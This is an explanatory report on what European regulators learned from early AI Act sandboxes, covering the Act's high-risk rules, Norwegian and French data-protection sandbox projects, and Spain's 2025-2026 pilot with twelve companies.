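# What regulators learned from early AI Act sandboxes and from supervision before enforcement

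## The rules that regulators tried out before they applied

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems will not apply before December 2027. Regulators began trying out such rules much earlier. Spain ran a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies worked towards the high-risk requirements with guidance from officials. Data protection authorities and other national bodies ran smaller trials. For a year from August 2025, the European Commission supervised providers of general-purpose AI models without yet having the power to fine them. What these authorities could learn depended on what the law requires and how much it leaves open.

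### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only after meeting a long list of requirements. The great majority of systems fall into the two lowest levels, which pose limited risk or none.

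Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first way is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's credit or identifying them remotely by their faces. The second is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. Software that keeps a surgical robot safe would be a typical case.

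Both routes into the high-risk category have exceptions. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may exempt its Annex III system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

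In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the range of products directly subject to the AI Act's requirements. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. The AI Act's requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery.

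Companies had little official help in working out where they fit in this scheme. The Commission was required to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026 but missed the deadline. It then released a draft that was open for comment until 23 June, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026).

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

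The core requirements stand in Articles 9 to 15 of the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces:

- Risk management: the provider runs a process throughout the system's life to find risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remainder is "acceptable".
- Data: the provider trains, validates and tests the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, and examines them for bias.
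- Technical documentation: before the system goes on sale, the provider compiles a file from which an authority can judge compliance, and afterwards keeps it current.
- Logging: the system automatically records events over its lifetime, so that people can trace how it behaved.
- Transparency: the provider supplies instructions that tell the deployer (the organisation using the system) what it is for, how accurate it proved in testing and what may make it fail.
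- Human oversight: the people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, overrule it and stop it.
- Accuracy: the system reaches a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose, and the provider declares that level in the instructions.
- Robustness: the system copes as well as possible with errors and faults, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings.
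- Cybersecurity: the system withstands outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for everything from design control to reporting serious incidents. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that its AI system meets the requirements.

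### Who checks, and what a standard adds

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets these requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Most Annex III uses do not require an independent inspector. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page that reproduces and summarizes the rule, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex assess themselves through a procedure called internal control. Those points cover everything on the list except biometrics, so internal control applies to both an employer's recruitment software and a bank's credit-scoring tool.

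Biometric systems face a stricter rule, which depends on harmonised standards. These are technical documents that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. If the provider of a biometric system has applied the harmonised standards in full, it can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for harmonised standards, have the same effect. The notified body examines the quality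 management system and the technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out.

For most products under Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the AI Act's amended Article 43, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

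When a standard is missing, therefore, the maker of a face-recognition system must use an outside assessor. The maker of recruitment software still assesses itself, but without agreed criteria, and no outsider has to read its file before the product goes on the market. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

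### What a sandbox is for, and what a participant gets

Regulatory sandboxes come from finance, where supervisors used them to help new firms deal with rules written for banks. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) contrasts finance with the AI Act, which covers a much broader range of risks. Under the Act, a sandbox is a controlled framework in which a company develops, trains, tests or validates an innovative AI system for a limited time before selling it. The company and the authority first agree on a plan that sets the objectives, methods, conditions and timeframe, and may include trials in real-world conditions. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, describes the work as examining new and complex legal questions under the authorities' guidance, so that the system complies by the time it reaches the market.

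The European Commission's *Article 58* says that selection for sandboxes must be transparent and fair, applicants must have an answer within three months, and small firms take part free of charge apart from exceptional costs. Participation in one member state has the same legal effect in all the others. Authorities are also meant to use sandboxes to develop tools for testing and benchmarking qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This last aim matters most for assessing what the early trials produced, because it means regulators learn from sandboxes too.

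A participant receives two documents from the authority. One is written proof, provided on request, of the activities that the company has successfully carried out. The other is an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. The company can use both in its conformity assessment or when an authority later inspects its product. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale) must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". This is much weaker than a presumption of conformity, because an assessor can still find that a system with a favourable exit report does not comply.

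Authorities also cannot fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57* extends this protection to other laws, such as data protection law, where the authorities responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance.

Sandbox participants are not exempt from the rules. Genicot (2025) observes that the Act does not explicitly allow derogations from its requirements, and that the flexibility it offers consists of limited sanctions. Participants also remain liable for any damage they cause to third parties.

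The public doesn't automatically learn anything either. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, may read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the report may be published only if both the company and the authority agree. So an authority may learn a lot from a sandbox that no outsider can verify. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) relays a more basic warning from the World Bank, based on experience in finance, that extra administrative work and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits of a sandbox.

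### Systems and models have different supervisors

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the finished product that someone uses. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose models everywhere in the EU. Providers of these models have their own duties, set out in a separate chapter of the Act.

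The amended Article 75 moves some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office alone supervises a system that runs on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It would normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority would supervise a recruitment tool that another firm builds on that model. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, even where the model and system share a developer.

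The amended Act also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, but only for the AI systems it supervises. The Act does not provide for sandboxes that test a general-purpose model itself, so regulators can learn about the most capable models from sandboxes only indirectly, through products built on them.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission recalled the original plan, under which the rules for high-risk systems would start to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The legislature changed those dates at the last moment. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The regulation bears the date of 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The main dates are now these:

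| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers apply |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; the Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working sandbox, its own or a joint one |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to Annex I products |

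A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Some systems already on sale may therefore never go through a conformity assessment, and their makers' voluntary documentation could be the only evidence available.

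### Requirements without a method

Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined in advance. It might measure how often the software ranks suitable candidates near the top, or how much the results differ between women and men. The Act does not prescribe either measure, and it sets no limit on how large the difference may be. Article 15 instead directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers in 2024 did not think adequate ones existed.

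Documentation raises the same difficulty. Annex IV lists the topics the technical file must cover, but a company can treat each in a paragraph or in fifty pages. The Commission has yet to publish official templates. The European Union's amending regulation requires it to produce a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, with no deadline, and, by 2 September 2027, a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans (how a provider will track its system once it is in use).

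Harmonised standards were supposed to fill most of these gaps, but they were late. The legislature postponed the high-risk rules, citing this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities. An official reviewing the recruitment company's file in 2025 would have had the same articles to work from as the people who wrote it, and no agreed way to run the tests or judge how thorough the file was.

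## The first supervised AI trials by data protection authorities, 2020 to 2024

Several European data protection authorities had been examining individual AI systems with their developers for years before any AI Act sandbox took participants. These authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which also applies in Norway, which is outside the EU. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, opened a sandbox for "responsible AI" in autumn 2020, and France's, CNIL, opened one for personal data in 2021. Both gave selected organisations several months of advice on how the GDPR applied to a system they were developing.

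### How Norway chose and ran its projects

Datatilsynet based much of its working method on that of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which already ran a sandbox for products that use personal data. The consultancy Agenda Kaupang described the Norwegian version in an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned, *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023). A project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the guidance and fall under Datatilsynet's authority. Staff from several disciplines interviewed every applicant. An outside group, which included the national equality ombud, helped judge the benefit to society, and Datatilsynet's management made the final choice. The first four rounds drew 25, 21, 11 and 6 applications for a total of 13 places.

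Datatilsynet also looked for projects that raised questions other organisations shared. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) draws on the sandbox's documents and interviews with three officials, one of whom described the aim as "helping many by helping one". The officials said they turned away clearly illegal projects and those with little public value, but would not give details of the projects they rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the selection shaped the results.

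About two thirds of the applications in those four rounds came from the private sector, but nine of the 16 projects that Datatilsynet had run by the end of 2024 dealt explicitly with public services or administration. Paul and Åm attribute this to large Norwegian public bodies having more staff and experience to commit than start-ups.

A project normally lasted three to six months and included three to five workshops. Datatilsynet supplied a project manager, who spent about half their time on it, and usually two more people, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Datatilsynet could not grant exemptions from the law, did not approve products, and had no platform for testing them. The participants brought the system and most of the engineering knowledge. Six ministries paid for the scheme. Its budget rose from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, and the government made the scheme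 permanent in 2023.

### France picked a theme for each round

CNIL devoted its first round to digital health. It supported 12 projects, four of them in depth, according to its press kit on its work in 2021. The second round covered educational technology. CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech* (2023) names the eight main projects of the two rounds. In one, Lille University Hospital and the research institute Inria worked on federated learning across several health data warehouses, a technique for training a shared model without pooling the underlying records.

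Only the third round was specifically about AI. CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services “sandbox”* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the authority chose four AI projects in public services for individual support and offered some help to four more. France Travail, the public employment service, wanted a tool to help its advisers suggest training courses to jobseekers. The city authority of Nantes wanted to compare households' water use with a reference household's and advise them on their consumption.

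CNIL released its advice in spring 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the main points in *National Commission for Informatics and Liberties adopted recommendations on sandbox project*. CNIL advised France Travail to ensure human intervention so that the tool does not end up making the decisions, to feed it less personal data, which would also make the results more relevant, and to guard against biases that could lead to discrimination. For Nantes, CNIL addressed the legal basis for obtaining the data and ways of anonymising or pseudonymising them. CNIL's *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025) presents this advice as a summary of the main recommendations, based on information from the project teams and discussions with them. Readers therefore rely largely on the participants' own descriptions of their systems.

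### A forecast of sick leave

NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, entered the Norwegian sandbox in spring 2021 with a tool that was almost ready for use. Norwegian law requires a meeting between an employee on long-term sick leave, the employer and NAV by week 26, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to call one. It suspected that it was holding too many, and wanted a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last. In an early design, an adviser would decide whether to call a meeting after seeing the prediction, three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one.

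The first legal question was whether NAV could use people's data for this purpose. Under the GDPR, a public body can process personal data without consent if it needs them for an official task, but a national law has to provide a clear enough basis. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law should be. The exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), therefore separates using the model from developing it. Using the model involves processing data about the person whose case NAV is handling, and existing social insurance law could cover that. To develop the model, NAV needed the diagnoses, sick-leave histories and free-text notes of many people who were no longer on sick leave. Datatilsynet doubted that the same provisions covered this. Since NAV could not lawfully use a model that it had developed unlawfully, the doubt applied to the whole tool.

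The project also examined how much of the decision NAV could automate. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This rule does not apply if an adviser makes the final decision and actually weighs the prediction. An adviser with too many cases might accept every prediction without weighing it, so the report recommends training and routines for detecting this.

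NAV hoped eventually to fully automate the decision whether to call a meeting. An automated summons might be unlawful, because employees must attend a meeting once it is called and could, in the extreme case, lose sick pay if they stay away. But an automated decision not to hold a meeting might be acceptable, as long as the employee had a real chance to ask for one.

Checking the model for fairness created a conflict within data protection. NAV could test for discrimination using information the model already contained, but a fuller check could mean collecting additional sensitive details about the people NAV was trying to protect.

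The report recommended a new law to provide a clear basis for developing such models. Paul and Åm, who interviewed officials in the second half of 2024, found no sign that anyone had followed up on the recommendation.

### A police bot and an office assistant

The legal difference between using an AI system and training it came up repeatedly. The Norwegian Police University College and the University of Agder were developing PrevBOT, a tool to detect adults grooming children in open online chats. Datatilsynet found no legal basis for processing live chats to train the model, and considered the law on police databases an insufficient basis for training it on old criminal cases. In a project on software that sorts and archives public bodies' email, it concluded that permission to use AI for archiving did not necessarily cover continuing to train the algorithm on the messages. Datatilsynet could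 probably have identified this distinction through legal analysis alone, but the sandbox showed how many ordinary public-sector projects it affected.

A later project came closer to a practical test. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted to know whether a public body could responsibly use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a large language model and can search a user's documents and email. According to Paul and Åm, NTNU mapped 15 typical administrative processes and picked three to examine: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. It then gave 15 employees full access to the assistant.

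Problems appeared even though these employees had carefully tidied their files first. If a student wrote to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot gained access to the student's health information without the student's consent. Copilot could also create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting. Datatilsynet advised organisations to spell out the consequences for privacy, map the data they hold and limit the assistant to defined tasks. NTNU decided against a full rollout.

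Fifteen users are too few to show how often such things happen. But the project revealed risks that came from how one workplace stored its data, and the model's supplier could hardly have found them by testing the model alone.

### A shared method, and its limits

In these trials, the authority and the participant agreed on a few legal questions. Lawyers and technical staff then worked through the system together, looking at where the personal data came from, what the model did with them and whom the result affected. Several Norwegian projects produced or improved a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's standard analysis of risks to individuals, and some held focus groups with the people who would use the system. The participants and Datatilsynet wrote the report together during the project. Sweden's authority, IMY, worked in much the same way. *Disclosure of Public Records Using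 AI*, IMY's report on a 2024 project, describes how the authority gave guidance orally in workshops and then summarised its reasoning in a public report.

The authorities enforced data protection law, so they examined whether an organisation had a lawful basis for using the data, treated people fairly and explained itself to them. Akershus University Hospital, for example, brought Datatilsynet an algorithm that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms, and the project team discussed where bias might arise and proposed measures against discrimination. The AI Act also sets requirements for the product, such as robustness and conformity assessment, which the data protection sandboxes did not set out to test. Genicot found that none of these sandboxes offered technical infrastructure.

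Some of this work is relevant to the AI Act. The question of whether NAV's advisers would really weigh a prediction relates closely to the Act's human oversight requirement, and the discussions of bias relate to its data rules. An official with experience of these projects would know what to ask about both, but would have had much less practice in judging whether a robustness test was sound.

### What the evaluators found

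Agenda Kaupang based its evaluation on documents and 25 interviews: two with Datatilsynet's staff, six with project participants, 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, and four with the ministries that paid for the scheme. A computer scientist and a law firm helped, and the exit reports received both technical and legal review. The participants were very satisfied. Several valued having a partner who questioned their assumptions, and Agenda Kaupang thought it unlikely that participants could have gained as much elsewhere.

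This last judgement rests on weak evidence. The six had all received free advice from their own regulator. The evaluators had no comparison group of similar projects outside the sandbox and left out cost-effectiveness. Their criticisms are more convincing, because Datatilsynet's own staff agreed with several of them. The agency had too little technical expertise to match the stronger teams or to advise the weaker ones properly, and it took too long to approve the exit reports.

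The sandbox's benefit to anyone outside its projects was harder to establish. Its newsletter grew from 115 to 591 recipients between August 2021 and March 2023, but Datatilsynet did little to measure whom its material reached. Several experts thought it mainly reached "menigheten" ("the congregation"), meaning people who already followed data protection.

A year later, the Norwegian government's management agency, DFØ, reviewed Datatilsynet as a whole in *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* (2024). Many of the organisations interviewed wanted more of the concrete guidance that the sandbox provided, but Datatilsynet was already short of capacity and took about a year to handle a complaint. An official told Paul and Åm that sandbox work meant forgoing enforcement action that Datatilsynet ought to take. Datatilsynet also had no arrangement for checking what participants did after a project ended.

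Paul and Åm also see a conflict of roles. An official who worked on the NAV case spoke of pressing the ministry for new legislation wherever the law hindered innovation, although Datatilsynet's job is to enforce that law. The objection seems only partly right in NAV's case. The GDPR calls for a clear basis in national law, and asking parliament to write one opens the question to public debate. It would be more worrying if a regulator quietly interpreted the existing provisions more generously to keep a promising project alive.

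### The case for publishing each project

Datatilsynet made openness a condition of entry and published both the project plans and the exit reports. One reason was fairness, since private advice from the regulator would give a company an advantage over its competitors. Staff also feared that without wide publication the sandbox would amount to free consultancy.

Published findings can also be combined. In January 2023 Datatilsynet drew on three projects for a general report, with a checklist, on how to inform people about the use of AI. Publication lets outsiders examine the regulator too. Largely because the reports were public, Paul and Åm could study how Datatilsynet handled its two roles and notice that NAV's legal problem remained unsolved.

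Agenda Kaupang's technical review found solid lessons for developers in some of the published exit reports and little more than description in others. The legal review found few references to case law or to guidance from other authorities. The evaluators suggested more technical depth, separate versions for different readers and an index of questions that recur across projects.

Openness may also lead participants to hold back and officials to soften their criticism to preserve trust, a risk that Paul and Åm raise. Applications did fall from 25 to 6, but Datatilsynet attributed this to less advertising and, in the third round, a narrower call for projects. Officials reported that nothing "horrific" had come up in the discussions, partly because most projects were at an early stage. Many participants were also public bodies with few trade secrets to protect. A company with a finished high-risk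 product has more to lose from a critical report, and Norway's experience offers little guidance on whether it would accept the same terms.

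## Spain's AI sandbox from the 2023 decree to its close in June 2026

The Spanish government calls its pilot Europe's first AI sandbox, although Norway and France had already advised AI projects on data protection law in their own sandboxes. In Spain, companies worked through the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, adapted their products and rehearsed a conformity assessment. SEDIA, the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, ran the pilot from within Spain's digital ministry. AESIA, the country's new supervisory agency for AI, helped review the companies' work.

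### A decree for a law still under negotiation

Spain had planned to start testing in October 2022 and expected results in the second half of 2023, according to Boston Global Forum's *Shifting sands for AI in Europe*. The government did not open pre-registration for companies and experts until October 2023 (ESMARTCITY, 2023), and participants began work only in April 2025.

The government set the sandbox's rules in *Real Decreto 817/2023* of 8 November 2023 (BOE, 2023). SEDIA was to find out how workable the requirements were, have participants assess their own compliance, and evaluate their plans for monitoring their systems after sale. The government expected the pilot to produce a report on good practices and conclusions, and technical guides based on the participants' experience. SEDIA could share these with the European Commission and the standardisation bodies. The decree also raised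 the possibility of software that would let a company make a first, non-binding check of its own compliance.

The decree was based on the position that member states had adopted in November 2022, because the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The government hurried the decree into force the day after publication, but SEDIA did not invite applications until 20 December 2024, 13 months later, when the Act was already law. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Civil Service explains on its page about the call that SEDIA used the final requirements. Participants therefore did not have to prepare for an outdated draft. The delay also did less damage than it might have, because the European standards that the results were supposed to inform were late too.

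### Who could apply, and how SEDIA scored them

The call offered up to 12 places. It covered the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and products under the EU laws on machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). The decree also allowed general-purpose systems and the models behind them, but SEDIA limited the call to high-risk systems.

SEDIA presented the conditions at an information event on 9 January 2025, in slides titled *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (SEDIA, 2025). A system had to be on the market already or have reached about level 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic research at 1 to proven use at 9. Level 6 means roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Every bid had to include at least one small or medium-sized company or start-up. A provider could also bring organisations that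 used its system and partners that had helped develop it. Taking part was free and unpaid.

SEDIA scored the bids out of 100:

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Type of entities involved, such as small firms and users | 25 | none |
| Innovation or technical complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Quality of the technical report in the application | 10 | none |
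| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| Agreement with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | none |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The type of entity counted for five times as much as explainability, and a bid could score zero for explainability and still succeed. No criterion measured how serious a system's risks were or how hard the system would be to test. This scoring makes sense for a programme meant to help small companies prepare for the law, though one designed mainly to develop test methods would probably have weighted the criteria differently.

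### From 41 or 44 applications to 12 systems

Official sources disagree about how many applications SEDIA received. The ministry counted 44 in its press release of 3 April 2025, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), while AESIA counted 41 proposals in *Companies that are beginning to know the Regulation* (2025), a guide from the pilot. Three withdrawals may explain the difference. The file numbers in SEDIA's final decision of 24 April, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), run up to 044 but skip 005, 012 and 038, and under the decree, applicants who failed to complete a faulty application within ten days counted as having withdrawn.

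SEDIA ranked the bids within each sector and took the top two that passed. It then added one more medical product, so that the in vitro diagnostics law would have a case of its own. These were the 12 systems:

| Sector | Provider | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Rates people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | FCITICG, a Galician research foundation | Processes transcripts of emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre | 65.45 |
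| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises several faces at once in crowds filmed by surveillance cameras | 72.13 |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants for vacancies on the InfoJobs site | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with business projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents involving vehicles and crowds in transport facilities | 81.50 |
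| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in the remote management of electricity distribution | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions from a document of standard instructions | 63.33 |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat sleep problems with data from devices worn at home | 68.20 |
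| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of diseases such as diabetes from clinical and genetic data | 60.45 |

Ranking applications by sector made the group more varied but excluded some stronger applications. Galicia's health service scored 67.47 for a tool that searches patient records with generative AI, but narrowly missed a place because it came third among the medical devices. Shakers got in with 53.98 because employment had fewer strong applications. Medical devices accounted for 14 of the 41 applications that SEDIA decided, so ranking by score alone would have admitted more of them.

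Of the 29 unsuccessful applications, 11 missed a minimum score and eight met the minimums but lost to better applications in their sector. Another was a second system from Herta, which could enter only one. For the remaining nine, SEDIA found that the documents did not show the system to be high-risk.

These nine made up more than a fifth of the applications to a programme open only to high-risk systems. Some applicants may have explained themselves badly, but the number is consistent with the wider difficulty of classification, on which the Commission had published no guidelines at the time.

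The selection of participants limits what anyone can conclude from the pilot. All five applications from education, migration and justice failed, so officials gained no practical experience with software that marks exams or helps to assess asylum claims. They saw one to three systems in each sector they covered, enough to reveal difficulties but too few to show how common those difficulties are. The participants had volunteered, most had products on the market or close to it, and all received free expert help. A company with no help and little interest in the law would presumably find compliance harder.

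Because the systems were so far advanced, the pilot mostly involved fitting requirements to existing products. Officials had less chance to see how a company might build risk management or logging into a system from the start. The machinery results are also somewhat less directly useful now, because since July 2026 the AI Act's requirements apply to machinery only through the EU's separate machinery law. The only participant in that sector was Airbus's assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model.

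### The five phases

SEDIA planned for the pilot to last 12 to 13 months, in five phases. Its slides give the most detailed account of the plan.

Participants began with training on a set of technical guides that SEDIA had drafted before the pilot started. The companies were to take a unit on each guide, by video or in person. The material used five invented examples, including an insulin pump and software that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. No participant worked in law enforcement, so the police example could not draw on a real case from the pilot.

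Outside experts were also to give classes and advise the companies later on. SEDIA appointed 40 of them on 10 June 2025, about two months after the pilot's opening meeting. They were independent specialists with experience in universities, professional bodies, other associations or business.

In the second phase, the diagnosis, each system had to be compared with the requirements to find where it fell short. A company whose tool ranks job applicants might find, for instance, that it had never compared the tool's results for women and men. The provider then drew up an adaptation plan with its partners and any organisation using the system. The plan included the measures needed, weekly goals, an estimate of the effort, staff assignments and a timetable. Everyone involved had to commit to it before the work began.

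In the third phase, which the ministry expected to take about six months, the companies carried out their plans. They worked in short development cycles, called sprints, and tested successive versions with users. They made the changes in their own technical environments and, as in Norway, did not move their systems to a state-run test platform. SEDIA stayed in contact throughout, and the experts gave advice.

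In the fourth phase, each provider assessed its system against every guide, signed a declaration of compliance and submitted its technical documentation and a plan for post-market monitoring. SEDIA and AESIA analysed these documents. AESIA or another body then took the provider through a simulated conformity assessment.

In the last phase, the companies completed their monitoring plans, SEDIA checked them for possible risks, and the companies carried out the plans while reporting back. This phase was to take place online.

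AESIA's guide also counts five phases, but divides the work slightly differently from the slides. When the pilot closed, the ministry described only three: training and consultancy, analysis and adaptation, and a final stage on compliance. It did not mention monitoring after sale, so outsiders cannot tell how far the companies got with it.

### What the simulated assessment could test

The AI Act provides for different forms of conformity assessment, so how closely the simulation matched the real procedure varied by participant. Adevinta will be able to assess its ranking tool itself when the rules apply, so AESIA's review of its documents was stricter than the real procedure. Herta may need a notified body for its face-recognition system, so its simulation was closer to what the company can expect.

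AESIA briefly described the simulations in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). It reported that participants had tested requirements for governance and documentation, such as risks, data traceability and human oversight. They had also tested technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias, meaning differences in how well a system works for different groups of people. AESIA did not report the results, the thresholds companies had to meet or how much of the testing it had done itself. The slides mention officials analysing documents but not running independent tests.

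Another weakness of SEDIA's method was that participants assessed themselves against the same guides they had used to learn what to do. A company that followed a guide could therefore pass even if the guide's requirements were too weak. The method was a reasonable way to find confusing instructions or excessive paperwork. But SEDIA would have needed a separate measure, such as error rates before and after the adaptation, to find out whether following the guides made a system safer or fairer.

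It is also unclear how strictly anyone checked compliance at the end. The ministry released two Spanish versions of its closing press release, both dated 12 June 2026. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the final stage as "verification" of compliance with the AI Act, while the other version calls it "support" for compliance. Verification implies that an official reached a judgement on each system, while support could mean only advice. Both descriptions may be partly true, since SEDIA and AESIA taught, advised and reviewed the same companies.

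### What taking part was worth legally

The self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox, except that the decree let a company use it as a reference for a later conformity assessment under the AI Act. It did not replace that assessment, and the ministry warned on its page about the call that taking part did not mean a system had passed.

Other laws still applied in full. A medical device not yet on the market had to go through its own sector's assessment before sale, separately from the sandbox, although the body responsible for that assessment could observe the self-assessment. Companies that used personal data had to comply with data protection law and declare this in their applications.

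Providers that completed the programme were to receive a certificate of participation and an evaluation report. The AI Act requires assessors to take a sandbox exit report positively into account. It is unclear whether they would have to treat Spain's evaluation reports the same way, because the decree predates the Act and set up the pilot under national law. Participants also faced no fines under the high-risk rules, which were not yet in force, so the pilot could not show whether the Act's protection from fines makes companies more open with a regulator.

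SEDIA promised to keep participants' information permanently confidential. This may have encouraged companies such as Herta or Dedomena to reveal weaknesses in products they were selling. But it also means outsiders know much less about what happened to each system than about the projects in Norway.

### What Spain published

The pilot's main product is a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published online in December 2025. The minister, Óscar López, presented them as the outcome of work with 12 companies. The ministry added in its press release, *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), that they contained the conclusions from the experience. The guides are not binding, and AESIA intended to revise them as European standards developed and once the Digital Omnibus had changed the Act.

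At that point the pilot still had six months to run. AESIA reported that simulated assessments had already taken place, so the first edition could draw on some of them, but not on anything the companies learned later, including most of any lessons from monitoring their systems.

Besides the guides, SEDIA promised at the information event to publish a report on the sandbox's results. The decree also provided for a report with good practices and conclusions. It is unclear whether SEDIA has published such a report. The ministry's website has a heading for results, but no version of the closing press release mentions a results report or gives any findings. In June 2026 AESIA still listed publishing good practices from the programme among its next steps.

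Such a report could contain information that the guides lack. Every adaptation plan estimated the effort involved, so SEDIA should know roughly how much work 12 companies expected compliance to take. One of its stated aims was to assess the impact of the Act's obligations, and small firms would have good reason to want those figures. The diagnoses would also show which requirements the companies most often failed to meet at the start. SEDIA could probably publish much of this without breaking its promise of confidentiality if it removed the companies' names, although some would be easy to recognise in a group of 12.

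At the closing event on 12 June 2026, María González Veracruz, the secretary of state who heads SEDIA, presented diplomas for the eleven systems that had completed the programme. The ministry did not name the twelfth system or explain why it had left. The rules allowed participants to withdraw. In December 2025 the ministry had still listed all 12 companies as participants, so the departure may have come later. Regulators would learn more from the departure if the company had given up on the requirements than if it had changed its business plans.

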